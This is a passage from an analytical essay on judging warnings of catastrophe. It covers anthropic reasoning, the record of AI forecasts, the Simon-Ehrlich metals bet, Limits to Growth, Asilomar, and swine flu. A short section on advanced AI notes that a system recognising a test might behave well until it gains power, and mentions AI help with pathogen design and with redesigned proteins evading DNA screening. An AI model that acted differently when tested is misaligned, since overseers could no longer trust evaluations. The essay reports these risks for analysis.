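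Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the same selection makes people underestimate natural dangers such as asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions. In their example, an enormous eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening during a given period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Out of 2,000 planets like this, 1,000 would have no eruption, and 100 of the other 1,000 would still have people. Only 1 in 11 of the 1,100 inhabited planets would have an eruption in its past, though the true chance is 5.5 times as high. If no one could survive an eruption, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for such events.

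In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders would not destroy the earth, because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that the earth's survival is no evidence that colliders are safe, since nobody could have observed anything else.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects this reasoning. He accepts that survivors would usually find fewer eruptions than the true rate implies. But long survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and he shows that over a long record the two effects cancel. Suppose people survive 22 periods and find traces of two eruptions. This table compares a true chance of 1 in 11 per period with a true chance of 1 in 2, if an eruption still kills everyone 90 percent of the time:

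| Evidence | Which chance it favours | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all 22 periods | 1 in 11 | About 79,000 to 1 |
| The survivors found only two eruptions | 1 in 2 | About 15 to 1 |
| Both together | 1 in 11 | About 5,000 to 1 |

The survivors should therefore believe roughly what the record suggests, that eruptions happen in about one period out of 11. According to Thomas, Ćirković and colleagues get the factor of 5.5 by considering the second row and ignoring the first.

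Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the earth's history and would exist whether or not humanity had died out. She can clearly treat humanity's long survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on the earth, knows the same facts about its history. They differ only in who they are, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change the estimate. He acknowledges that philosophers disagree about his assumption on how people should reason when the number of people who ever exist depends on chance. His explanation of the 5.5 is still convincing, and anyone who wants to defend the anthropic shadow needs to identify some relevant fact that Jack knows and Jill doesn't.

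If Thomas is right, eighty years without a nuclear war and failed prophecies of extinction both count as ordinary evidence, but only about dangers that existed at the time. Humanity's survival over about 200,000 years shows that natural causes of extinction are rare. It can't show much about a weapon or machine that nobody had built yet. Ćirković and colleagues themselves say that deep history is generally a poor source of information about dangers people create.

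### The record of AI forecasts

Most of the failed forecasts that critics list are warnings of things that did not happen, but recent AI forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94 percent by September.

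In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

Todd took part in the debate he is scoring. He argued in March 2025 that AI might match human abilities by 2030, but he reports his own mistakes, including a revenue forecast that now looks too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports similar results for 38 questions from a 2022 tournament that have since been answered. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts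 8.6 percent. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they removed 0.01 million. Because the forecasters underestimated progress in one technology and overestimated it in another, officials could not have corrected the forecasts by always assuming faster or slower change.

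People who expected fast AI progress have been closer to the truth than those who expected slow progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, was one of the more accurate forecasts Todd examined, with events moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described. This record contradicts part of a common complaint about people who warn of an AI catastrophe. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes the writer Casey Mock's view that their predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception". Mock has a better case about politics, where he thinks they failed to foresee how impulsive officials would behave.

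Forecasters who correctly predicted rapid AI progress may still be wrong about catastrophe. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania says he thinks the prediction that AI would improve very quickly was clearly correct, but the prediction that it would transform the world has yet to come true. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effects on economic output or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters expected. For a forecast of catastrophe to come true, more has to happen: the systems must become capable of causing one, someone must misuse them or lose control of them, and every safeguard must then fail. High scores on mathematics tests are mainly evidence about whether the systems will become capable enough.

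The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and their estimates of any of the long-term risks. If skill at short-term forecasting carried over to long-term forecasting, the most accurate participants might have tended to agree about those risks. The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress, where the experts did better, therefore neither discredit their low estimate of extinction risk nor confirm the experts' higher one.

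Faster progress should still change the estimate. Suppose two people agree that the chance of AI surpassing humans by 2040 has risen from 30 to 60 percent. One thinks such an AI would have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other thinks 20 percent. The first person's estimate of the overall risk doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 percent, and the second's from 6 to 12 percent. They still differ by a factor of twenty because they have learned nothing about what the AI would do. Both estimates may need to rise further if rapid progress leaves less time to develop safeguards. Anyone who dismissed the danger only because the technology was decades away no longer has that reason to dismiss it.

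## How resource trends differ from novel technologies

Most of the failed warnings on lists like James Lewis's were about food, fuel and metals. How relevant those failures are to a warning about an engineered virus depends on why the predicted shortages did not happen.

### What people do when something runs short

Suppose a large copper mine closes and the world's supply falls. Buyers compete for the remaining copper and the price rises. Within weeks, factories waste less of it and scrap dealers pay more for old pipes. Over the next few years, builders switch to plastic pipes and power companies to aluminium cables. Mining companies reopen poor deposits that lost money at the old price, and geologists look for new ones. A new mine can take more than ten years to open, so copper may stay expensive for a long time, but eventually the extra supply and lower demand bring the price down. Nobody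 has to foresee any of this, because buyers and miners only have to respond to the price.

The economist Julian Simon thought a resource shortage would eventually leave people better off than if it had never happened. In a passage reprinted in The Daily Omnivore's *Simon–Ehrlich Wager* (2013), he argued that high prices lead inventors and entrepreneurs to look for solutions, that in a free society some of them succeed, and that prices then fall below their old level.

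Forecasters who divided a mineral's known reserves by annual use did not account for growth in reserves. Reserves include only the ore that companies have found and can mine at a profit, so they grow when exploration succeeds or the price rises. According to the Hoover Institution, the world had 19 billion tons of iron ore reserves in 1950. Miners dug up 37.6 billion tons over the next fifty years, yet reserves in 2000 were 140 billion tons.

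Prices played a smaller part in preventing famine. In the 1940s, about twenty years before India's harvests failed, plant breeders in Mexico began the work that led to the Green Revolution. Their new wheat had short stalks, so it could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over when farmers used more fertiliser. Foundations and governments paid for most of this research, and India's government guaranteed farmers a price for their grain. The remedy was almost ready when the shortage came, partly by luck. The share of people in developing countries who were undernourished had roughly halved by 2010 and was down to 8.2 percent in 2024, according to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*.

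Demand for food also grew more slowly than forecasters feared, because people had fewer children. As more children survived, parents needed fewer births to have the family they wanted. Schooling and city life made each child more expensive, and contraceptives became easier to get. More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries where women have fewer than 2.1 children on average, too few to replace the parents' generation.

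### The bet on five metals

Simon offered in *Social Science Quarterly* to bet $10,000 that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, accepted a smaller, ten-year bet on $1,000 worth of metals. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the contract covered $200 worth of each at the prices on 29 September 1980. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more on 29 September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if they cost less.

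The world's population grew from 4.4 to 5.3 billion during the bet, yet all five metals became cheaper after inflation. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) compares average prices in the bet's first and last years. Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60 percent and copper by around 20 percent, while nickel and chromium fell only slightly. Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07 in October 1990.

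The amount on the cheque has misled some people about how far prices fell. Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021) puts inflation over the decade at 57.4 percent, so the original $1,000 of metals would have cost about $1,574 in 1990 if they had kept their real value. They cost $1,003.93, which is 36 percent less. The difference is about $570, close to the amount on the cheque. Reason's figure of more than 50 percent seems to come from comparing the cheque with the original $1,000, which ignores ten years of inflation.

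Ehrlich said the bet meant nothing. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor. This comparison, like Alexander's story about doses of an untested drug, assumes the fatal ending that is in dispute. Ehrlich also said he worried less about metals than about the planet's declining ability to absorb the damage people do. Simon offered a second, larger bet on resources. Ehrlich wanted to bet instead that temperatures would rise, as they since have, but the two never agreed on terms.

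### Other decades

Simon was lucky with the dates of his bet against Ehrlich. Metal prices were high in 1980, and in 1985 the price of tin collapsed when an international council that had been supporting it ran out of money. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) repeated the bet for all 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2 percent of them, and the period from 1980 to 1990 was among his 15 worst.

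Other researchers got different results by changing the rules. Our World in Data simulated a separate bet on each metal in successive decades since 1900, and each man won about half the time. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *The Simon–Ehrlich bet re‐examined*, found that Simon would have won 69.9 percent of the time between 1900 and 2019, leaving out the war years. That exclusion is hard to justify because war is one way metals become scarce. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treated the bet as a financial trade in which Simon sold metals he did not own and hoped to buy them back cheaply. They found that Ehrlich would have won slightly more often.

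The 98 periods overlap heavily, so they contain only about ten separate decades of evidence. The size of the price changes is more informative than the number of wins. Kiel and colleagues calculate that the metals gained an average of 10.5 percent in real terms over ten years and 13.8 percent over 25. If growing scarcity had pushed prices up steadily, a gain of 10.5 percent every ten years would have compounded to about 28 percent over 25. Our World in Data finds that prices are close to those of 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year. Ehrlich could therefore have won most of the bets even though the metals were not running out. Kiel and colleagues are right that nobody should use Ehrlich's loss as an argument against conservation, but the longer record supports Simon's view of metals.

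### *The Limits to Growth* after fifty years

*The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study that warned of overshoot, used a computer model called World3, which links population, food, industry, resources and pollution. In its base case, the best ores run out and mining the rest takes more and more equipment. That leaves less investment for replacing worn-out factories. Industrial output falls, farms lose the machines and fertiliser they depend on, and eventually the death rate rises.

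*Reason* lists the *Limits to Growth* forecast among the prophecies Ehrlich wrongly believed, but the forecast's base case has not yet failed. *Limits to Growth Update*, a blog post that adds dates to the original chart, shows food and industrial output per person peaking between 2020 and 2030, and population peaking in the 2030s.

*Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared several World3 scenarios with recorded data. In the two that fitted best, growth stops within about a decade and decline follows, but only one ends in collapse, which pollution causes. The scenario with the smallest declines fitted worst, though the differences in fit were often small. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted a later version of World3 to fit the data better. The recalibrated model still shows a collapse during the coming decade, but most of the peaks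 are higher and come a few years later than before.

The timing of the recalibrated curve already looks doubtful. The curve implied a serious slump by 2025, but when Berndt Warm added recent figures for motor vehicle production in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, they did not follow it. Warm still expects a decline, but a later and more gradual one. Vehicles are a small part of industry, so this is evidence against the date rather than against the whole model.

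As with the doomsday equation, a good fit while a quantity is rising does not show when it will fall. The scenarios resemble one another until their peaks. The most important data are those on physical limits, and no accurate figures exist, so *Understanding Global Systems Today*, which fitted World3 to data from 1995 to 2012, did not assess overshoot. It found that people had invested more in reducing pollution and raising farm yields than the original settings assumed.

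World3 does not include prices, so it omits the incentive that led people to save copper. This omission is a bigger weakness for metals than for pollution, because nobody pays to emit carbon dioxide unless a government charges for it. Without a charge, the damage can grow while fuel stays cheap.

### What the responses depended on

The history of metals and food suggests six conditions that let people prevent a shortage from becoming a catastrophe:

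- There was a signal before the harm. Copper became expensive long before anyone had to do without it.
- Substitutes existed, or people could develop them in time.
- The problem grew gradually, over years or decades, which gave farmers time to plant new seed and miners time to dig.
- There was a long record of prices and harvests, so people could check a forecast and learn from earlier shortages.
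- Most of the damage was reversible. A factory that paid too much for tin one year could recover the next, though nobody could bring back people who had starved.
- No single actor could cause the whole loss. One bad mine or harvest removed only part of the supply.

Simon's argument depends on the last condition. He accepted that many of the people looking for solutions would fail, "at cost to themselves". A prospector who drills in the wrong place loses his own money, and others can try elsewhere. Trial and error would be reckless if one failure could kill everyone.

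### Where the conditions fail

An engineered pathogen that spreads between people meets few of these conditions. No price rises while somebody builds it, and doctors may first learn of it when patients arrive. If infections doubled every three days, 100 cases would become about 100 million in two months. Vaccines are the closest thing to a substitute. Scientists developed the first Covid-19 vaccines in less than a year, but governments had counted nearly two million deaths by the end of 2020. A small group might be able to start an epidemic that nobody could undo.

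The record is also short. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* mentions the 2001 anthrax letters, which infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so that attack shows little about how a contagious weapon would spread.

AI may make such a weapon easier to build. According to the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now give meaningful technical guidance on engineering pathogens. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices using these models had an accuracy of over 17 percent on computer-based biology tasks, compared with about 5 percent for novices without them. In August 2026, *Science* published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses.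 These viruses infect only bacteria and might help treat disease, but they show that AI can help design a complete virus.

Advanced AI could be dangerous if people lost control of it. Tests may give some warning, but a system that recognises a test might behave well until it has more power. Developers also cannot recall a model once other people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work.

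The largest disagreement is about whether the onset would be gradual. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, years of progress might take months. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #193* quotes a November 2026 stock-market filing in which the AI company Anthropic warns that it "may imminently" see dramatically faster progress because of AI. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that AI was roughly doubling the pace of Anthropic's research. But in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that AI's contribution to building better AI would need to be five to ten times stronger for the process to sustain itself. He admits that he may be underestimating AI, as other forecasters have.

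Some writers use analogies to make up for the missing record. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares thirteen dangers of superintelligence with historical events, such as Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire with a few hundred men. The examples show that a small, better-organised force can defeat a large one, but not how often this happens, because the essay is a deliberate collection of cases that ended badly.

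### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of the protective conditions still hold. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, because after a method is invented, companies still have to build useful products and people have to change how they work.

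Adopting a new technology takes time. Electric motors brought little gain in factory productivity for almost forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers first. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One company sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had done well in the company's own tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then a warning was of no use to the doctor.

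Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a dangerous AI system would usually show its faults in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down long before it could run a factory. They think engineers can also learn to detect a system that hides its faults, partly by examining its internal workings. That may be true, but it is a prediction about future engineering, whereas buyers could always see the price of copper.

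"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. It rejects nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands. For instance, a ban on AI that writes persuasive emails would obstruct honest businesses, while email filters and better browser security stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. To prevent biological attacks, the paper would rely mainly on controlling materials and screening orders for equipment and DNA. It also warns that if everyone depended on a few closely guarded models, one theft or technical failure could expose them all.

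The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* applied this argument to government powers in May 2026. It treats an intervention as more extraordinary if it responds to harm that has not happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification. Restrictions on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because bombs need scarce material. The paper argues that AI has no such bottleneck and that rivals can match the leading models within months, so a government trying to contain AI would need ever greater powers.

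The comparison with electricity is weakest for deliberate misuse, because a terrorist can use an AI system without anyone's approval, while a hospital may spend years deciding whether to trust one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, and base their case about misuse on whether defenders can keep up. They have good evidence from computer security. Programs that find software flaws far faster than people can have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them to make repairs. Biology may be less favourable to defenders. A 2025 RAND study by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, summarised in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, concluded that the attacker currently has the advantage.

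Building a weapon still takes practical skill, which supports defending the later steps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Novices who used language models got further through the procedures but were no more likely to finish the tasks in the time allowed. Newer models may help more. Steph Guerra, the lead author of another RAND report, told Axios in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

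In July 2026, Narayanan wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. His disagreement with people who fear a sudden loss of control is therefore largely about how likely such a break is and how quickly its effects would spread to the rest of the world.

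### A missing record weakens warnings too

Warnings about new technologies are harder to either dismiss or trust because there is no long record to check them against. In 1975, anyone who doubted Ehrlich's famine forecasts could look up the latest harvests. But a forecaster who gives engineered pandemics a 5 percent chance over the next decade may never see clear evidence of a mistake, even if the true chance is a hundred times smaller.

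Some uncertainties shrink with more research. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and further observations soon ruled out an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic loss of control over AI in the same category, because the true risk might be zero and research could help show whether it is. The asteroid was an easier case, since astronomers knew which measurements would settle the question and had years to make them.

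Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow change has to meet the same standard. They say that AI risk has no useful reference class, yet they use electricity and computers as one for how fast AI will spread. They can defend the difference, because there is a record of factories and hospitals adopting machines but none of superintelligence. But if AI took over much of the work of adopting AI, that record would become less relevant.

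*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* recommends resilience as an alternative to "the false comfort of prediction". Vaccine factories and secure hospital computers would be useful whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous, but other parts of its programme depend on a forecast. It cautiously favours releasing the weights of some models, and admits that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It allows for a change of course if AI develops differently, but a government could not take back weights that people had already copied.

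### Cod and recombinant DNA

Whether a warning concerns a resource or a new technology is not enough to determine how much belief it deserves. Warnings about resources can prove right, as they did for the northern cod of Newfoundland and Labrador. People had fished it for almost 500 years. In 1968 fleets of large foreign trawlers helped push the catch to about 800,000 tons, and it then fell sharply. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles in 1977, which put nearly all of the stock under one national authority.

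Government scientists expected the cod to recover, and for much of the 1980s they overestimated how many there were. They relied partly on the trawlers' catches, which stayed high because crews could still find where the remaining fish gathered. Fishermen working near the shore in small boats complained that the cod were becoming fewer and smaller. In 1989 the scientists lowered their estimates, and their usual rule for a safe catch implied a quota of about 125,000 tons. The government set it at 235,000 to protect jobs. It closed the fishery in July 1992, which put about 30,000 people out of work. The closure was supposed to last two years, but the commercial fishery did not reopen until 2024, on a much smaller scale.

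Records for cod went back further than those for almost any metal, and shoppers could easily buy other fish. But shop prices did not reflect how few cod were left, and the stock could not recover quickly. A higher price would also have made the last fish more profitable to catch, as in Hardin's pasture. Control by a single authority did not prevent the collapse, and because one authority was in charge, one mistaken estimate affected nearly the whole stock.

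Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, contradicts the other expectation. In the early 1970s some biologists feared that bacteria carrying foreign genes might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer or a new disease. The technique was new, and a single laboratory might have released bacteria that nobody could contain. About fifty years later, these epidemics have not happened, and manufacturers use the technique to make most of the world's insulin.

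Biologists could test the danger of genetically modified organisms in the laboratory, so they did not have to wait fifty years to learn that they had overestimated it. In the late 1970s American researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into gut bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria infected mice far less readily than the virus did. Such tests provide some evidence about how dangerous an organism is, much as prices provide evidence about how scarce a metal is. But these results do not prove that every modified organism is safe, particularly one designed to cause harm.

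### The label and the conditions

The conditions explain these cases much better than the label does. The table gives a rough judgment for each, though several of the AI entries are disputed.

| Condition | Metals and grain | Northern cod | Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | Engineered pathogens | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signal before the harm** | Yes, prices | Weak, because catches stayed high | Partly, from laboratory tests | Partly, from tests of AI and suspicious DNA orders | Partly, from tests and minor failures |
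| **Substitutes** | Yes | For shoppers, but not for fishing towns | Yes, weakened bacteria for risky experiments | Vaccines and treatments, after a delay | Other safeguards, unproven against superhuman systems |
| **Gradual onset** | Usually | Slow decline, then rapid collapse | Unknown at the time | No, once infection spreads | Disputed |
| **Long record** | Yes | Yes | No | Only for natural epidemics | Only for earlier technologies |
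| **Reversibility** | Mostly, except for deaths | Not for decades | Not if a harmful organism spread | No | Not for released models or a loss of control |
| **No single actor able to cause the whole loss** | Yes | Largely, except for the authority setting quotas | Uncertain | No | Disputed |

Recombinant DNA lacked several of the conditions, yet no disaster followed. The conditions show whether people are likely to have time to correct a mistake if a danger is real, and so how risky it would be to wait, but they do not show whether the danger is real.

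The earlier example of an action threshold can also include waiting. In that example, a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and an emergency power would halve that harm but do 20 units of its own. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, taking the power now has an expected harm of 45, which is 20 for the power plus 5 percent of 500. Waiting has an expected harm of 50 if no signal comes. If a reliable signal would come in time for the power to work just as well, waiting has an expected harm of 26, or 5 percent of 520. Waiting is therefore better if the chance of a timely signal is above about 21 percent. If the chance of catastrophe were 20 percent, the chance of a timely signal would have to be above 83 percent.

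Warning of a metal shortage would almost certainly have come in time to act, so even a correct forecast of scarcity would have been a poor reason to take emergency powers at once. With the easily made weapon of mass destruction that Bostrom imagines, the first warning might be the attack itself. Most real dangers fall between these two cases.

Governments can also create some of the missing conditions. A tax on carbon dioxide gives pollution a price. Checking orders for synthetic DNA can reveal a weapons project before anyone falls ill. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes American rules issued on 5 November 2026, which will take full effect in October 2027. Laboratories with federal life-science funding will have to buy from suppliers that verify their customers and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides,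 the units of DNA. The rules exempt privately funded buyers.

Such a signal has to be kept up to date. In October 2025 researchers reported that some proteins redesigned by AI could get past the screening software in computer tests, though they did not show that the proteins would be dangerous. Because the researchers found the flaw first, the screening companies were able to distribute corrections before the report appeared.

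## How governments acted after false alarms

Recombinant DNA proved far safer than some biologists had feared, and the American government loosened its rules gradually as evidence accumulated. Other governments have ended mistaken programmes abruptly or continued them for decades. Agencies blamed for one kind of error have sometimes later made the opposite one.

### Loosening the rules on recombinant DNA

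In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The next step was to put the new molecule into living bacteria, but Berg decided not to after another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns (Grace 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*). In July 1974 a committee chaired by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until somebody had assessed the risks. The committee could not enforce this, but Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone complied.

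About 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They had very little data on the risks. Most voted to resume, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, voted against the organisers' statement, although he had signed the call for a moratorium the year before.

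In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar proposals. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes four levels of laboratory. The lowest was like an ordinary hospital laboratory, and at the highest, scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. For some experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned a few experiments.

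These guidelines were a mild form of concentrated oversight. They were conditions of federal funding, not laws, though most companies followed them voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, including proposals to license laboratories or stop the research, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Massachusetts agreed that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless, and that foreign DNA could not turn it into a cause of disease. About 80 percent of experiments used this strain. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, gives the dates of the changes that followed:

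- **December 1978:** NIH reduced the precautions for most experiments and set up a procedure for further changes.
- **January 1980:** It relaxed the laboratory requirements for many K-12 experiments and let many researchers notify only a local safety committee.
- **November 1980:** It reduced the precautions again, including for work with other organisms.
- **July 1981:** It exempted most K-12 experiments from the guidelines.
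- **April 1982:** It simplified the guidelines but kept them mandatory for institutions that received its money.

Under the new procedure, anyone could propose a change. NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before a public meeting, where an advisory committee of scientists and lay members voted on it. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, proposed in 1981 to make the guidelines voluntary and abolish all penalties, but the committee eventually voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory.

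NIH's 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA research had no procedure for revision. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, a former member of the committee, thinks this may have been a bigger problem than their strictness. He suggests in his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, that proposals to revise the guidelines looked like attempts to violate them. Fredrickson adds that the restrictions agreed at Asilomar made it harder to find out how large the risks were. A ban on experiments that would test a danger may keep officials from learning that they can relax the rules.

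Walters estimates that the episode delayed the research by two or three years at most, and considers the caution at least partly reasonable given what scientists knew in 1975. By that estimate, the false alarm did little harm, but the procedure was only part of the reason. The scientists who had asked for the rules also wanted to do the experiments, which gave them a strong reason to relax the rules quickly. If the danger had been real, they might have relaxed them too soon. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees this kind of self-regulation by scientists as Asilomar's real legacy.

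### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976 government scientists identified an unusual influenza virus in soldiers at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. It resembled the virus that specialists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. One soldier had died, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 had caught the virus from one another. Searches elsewhere found no further spread, but few people under 50 had antibodies to it, and many specialists expected a pandemic roughly once a decade.

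Advisers to the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, met on 10 March. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a review commissioned by the next health secretary, found that most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but none gave a number at the meeting. One adviser, Russell Alexander, wanted to wait for more evidence before injecting 200 million people. According to the review, the advisers never settled at the meeting what evidence would justify using the vaccine or keeping it in storage.

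The agency's director, David Sencer, had to order the vaccine soon because manufacturers grew it in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters they needed. In his memo, he combined this urgent decision with the much less urgent decision to vaccinate everyone. He argued that the government could tolerate wasted money better than avoidable deaths. President Gerald Ford, who was running for election, announced the programme in March alongside the developers of the two polio vaccines.

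The manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits. Vaccination began in October, and about 45 million people were vaccinated in ten weeks. No epidemic came. Doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would be roughly 450 cases. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed it. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer.

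The review's main criticism was that Sencer had combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it. In their chapter *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the government should have made the vaccine at once but used it only after a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that their states could have vaccinated people within two months of such an outbreak.

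Neustadt and Fineberg estimated that the side effect killed about one person in every two million vaccinated, so vaccinating all 200 million Americans would have caused about 100 deaths. As a rough calculation, if a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans and vaccinating everyone in advance would have saved half of them, doing so would have saved lives on average as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 0.4 percent. That is well below even the lowest private estimate. But the better comparison is with storing the vaccine until a second outbreak. If waiting would have caused 1,000 more deaths in a pandemic, vaccinating at once was better only if the chance of a pandemic was above about 9 percent. If waiting would have caused 5,000 more deaths, the threshold was about 2 percent.

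Nobody knew the size of the side effect in March 1976, so the advisers could not have done this exact calculation. They could have compared their estimates of the chance of a pandemic, some of which were above the 9 percent threshold and some below. Neustadt and Fineberg found that public health officials considered it unprofessional to put a number on a judgment unsupported by laboratory evidence. As a result, Ford had no stated probability to revise when months passed without another case.

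In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate, but maintain that it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake. Edwin Kilbourne, the most prominent specialist to urge immediate vaccination, also defended his position in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Their argument is strong for ordering the vaccine but weaker for continuing to vaccinate healthy people in November, after nine months in which nobody had found the virus spreading.

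The government changed its approach. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended setting dates in advance for formally reconsidering any decision based on very little data. When another strain, Russian flu, arrived the following winter, officials proposed vaccinating mainly older people and those with chronic illnesses. Neustadt and Fineberg considered this plan appropriately modest, but thought fear of lawsuits might explain it just as well as any lesson from 1976.

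### Iraq's missing weapons

American intelligence agencies gave no usable warning of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and critics accused them of failing to piece together information they already had. In October 2002 the agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. President George W. Bush used these claims about the present to support a forecast that Iraq might attack the United States or arm terrorists. That month, Congress authorised him to use force as he judged necessary. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Official inquiries concluded that the agencies had collected too little good information and had not made clear how much they were assuming.

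*Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes a cycle called "accountability ping-pong". After an agency misses an attack, critics demand more warnings, so it issues them on weaker evidence. This causes false alarms, and other critics accuse it of crying wolf. The agency then requires stronger evidence before issuing a warning, which makes it more likely to miss the next attack.

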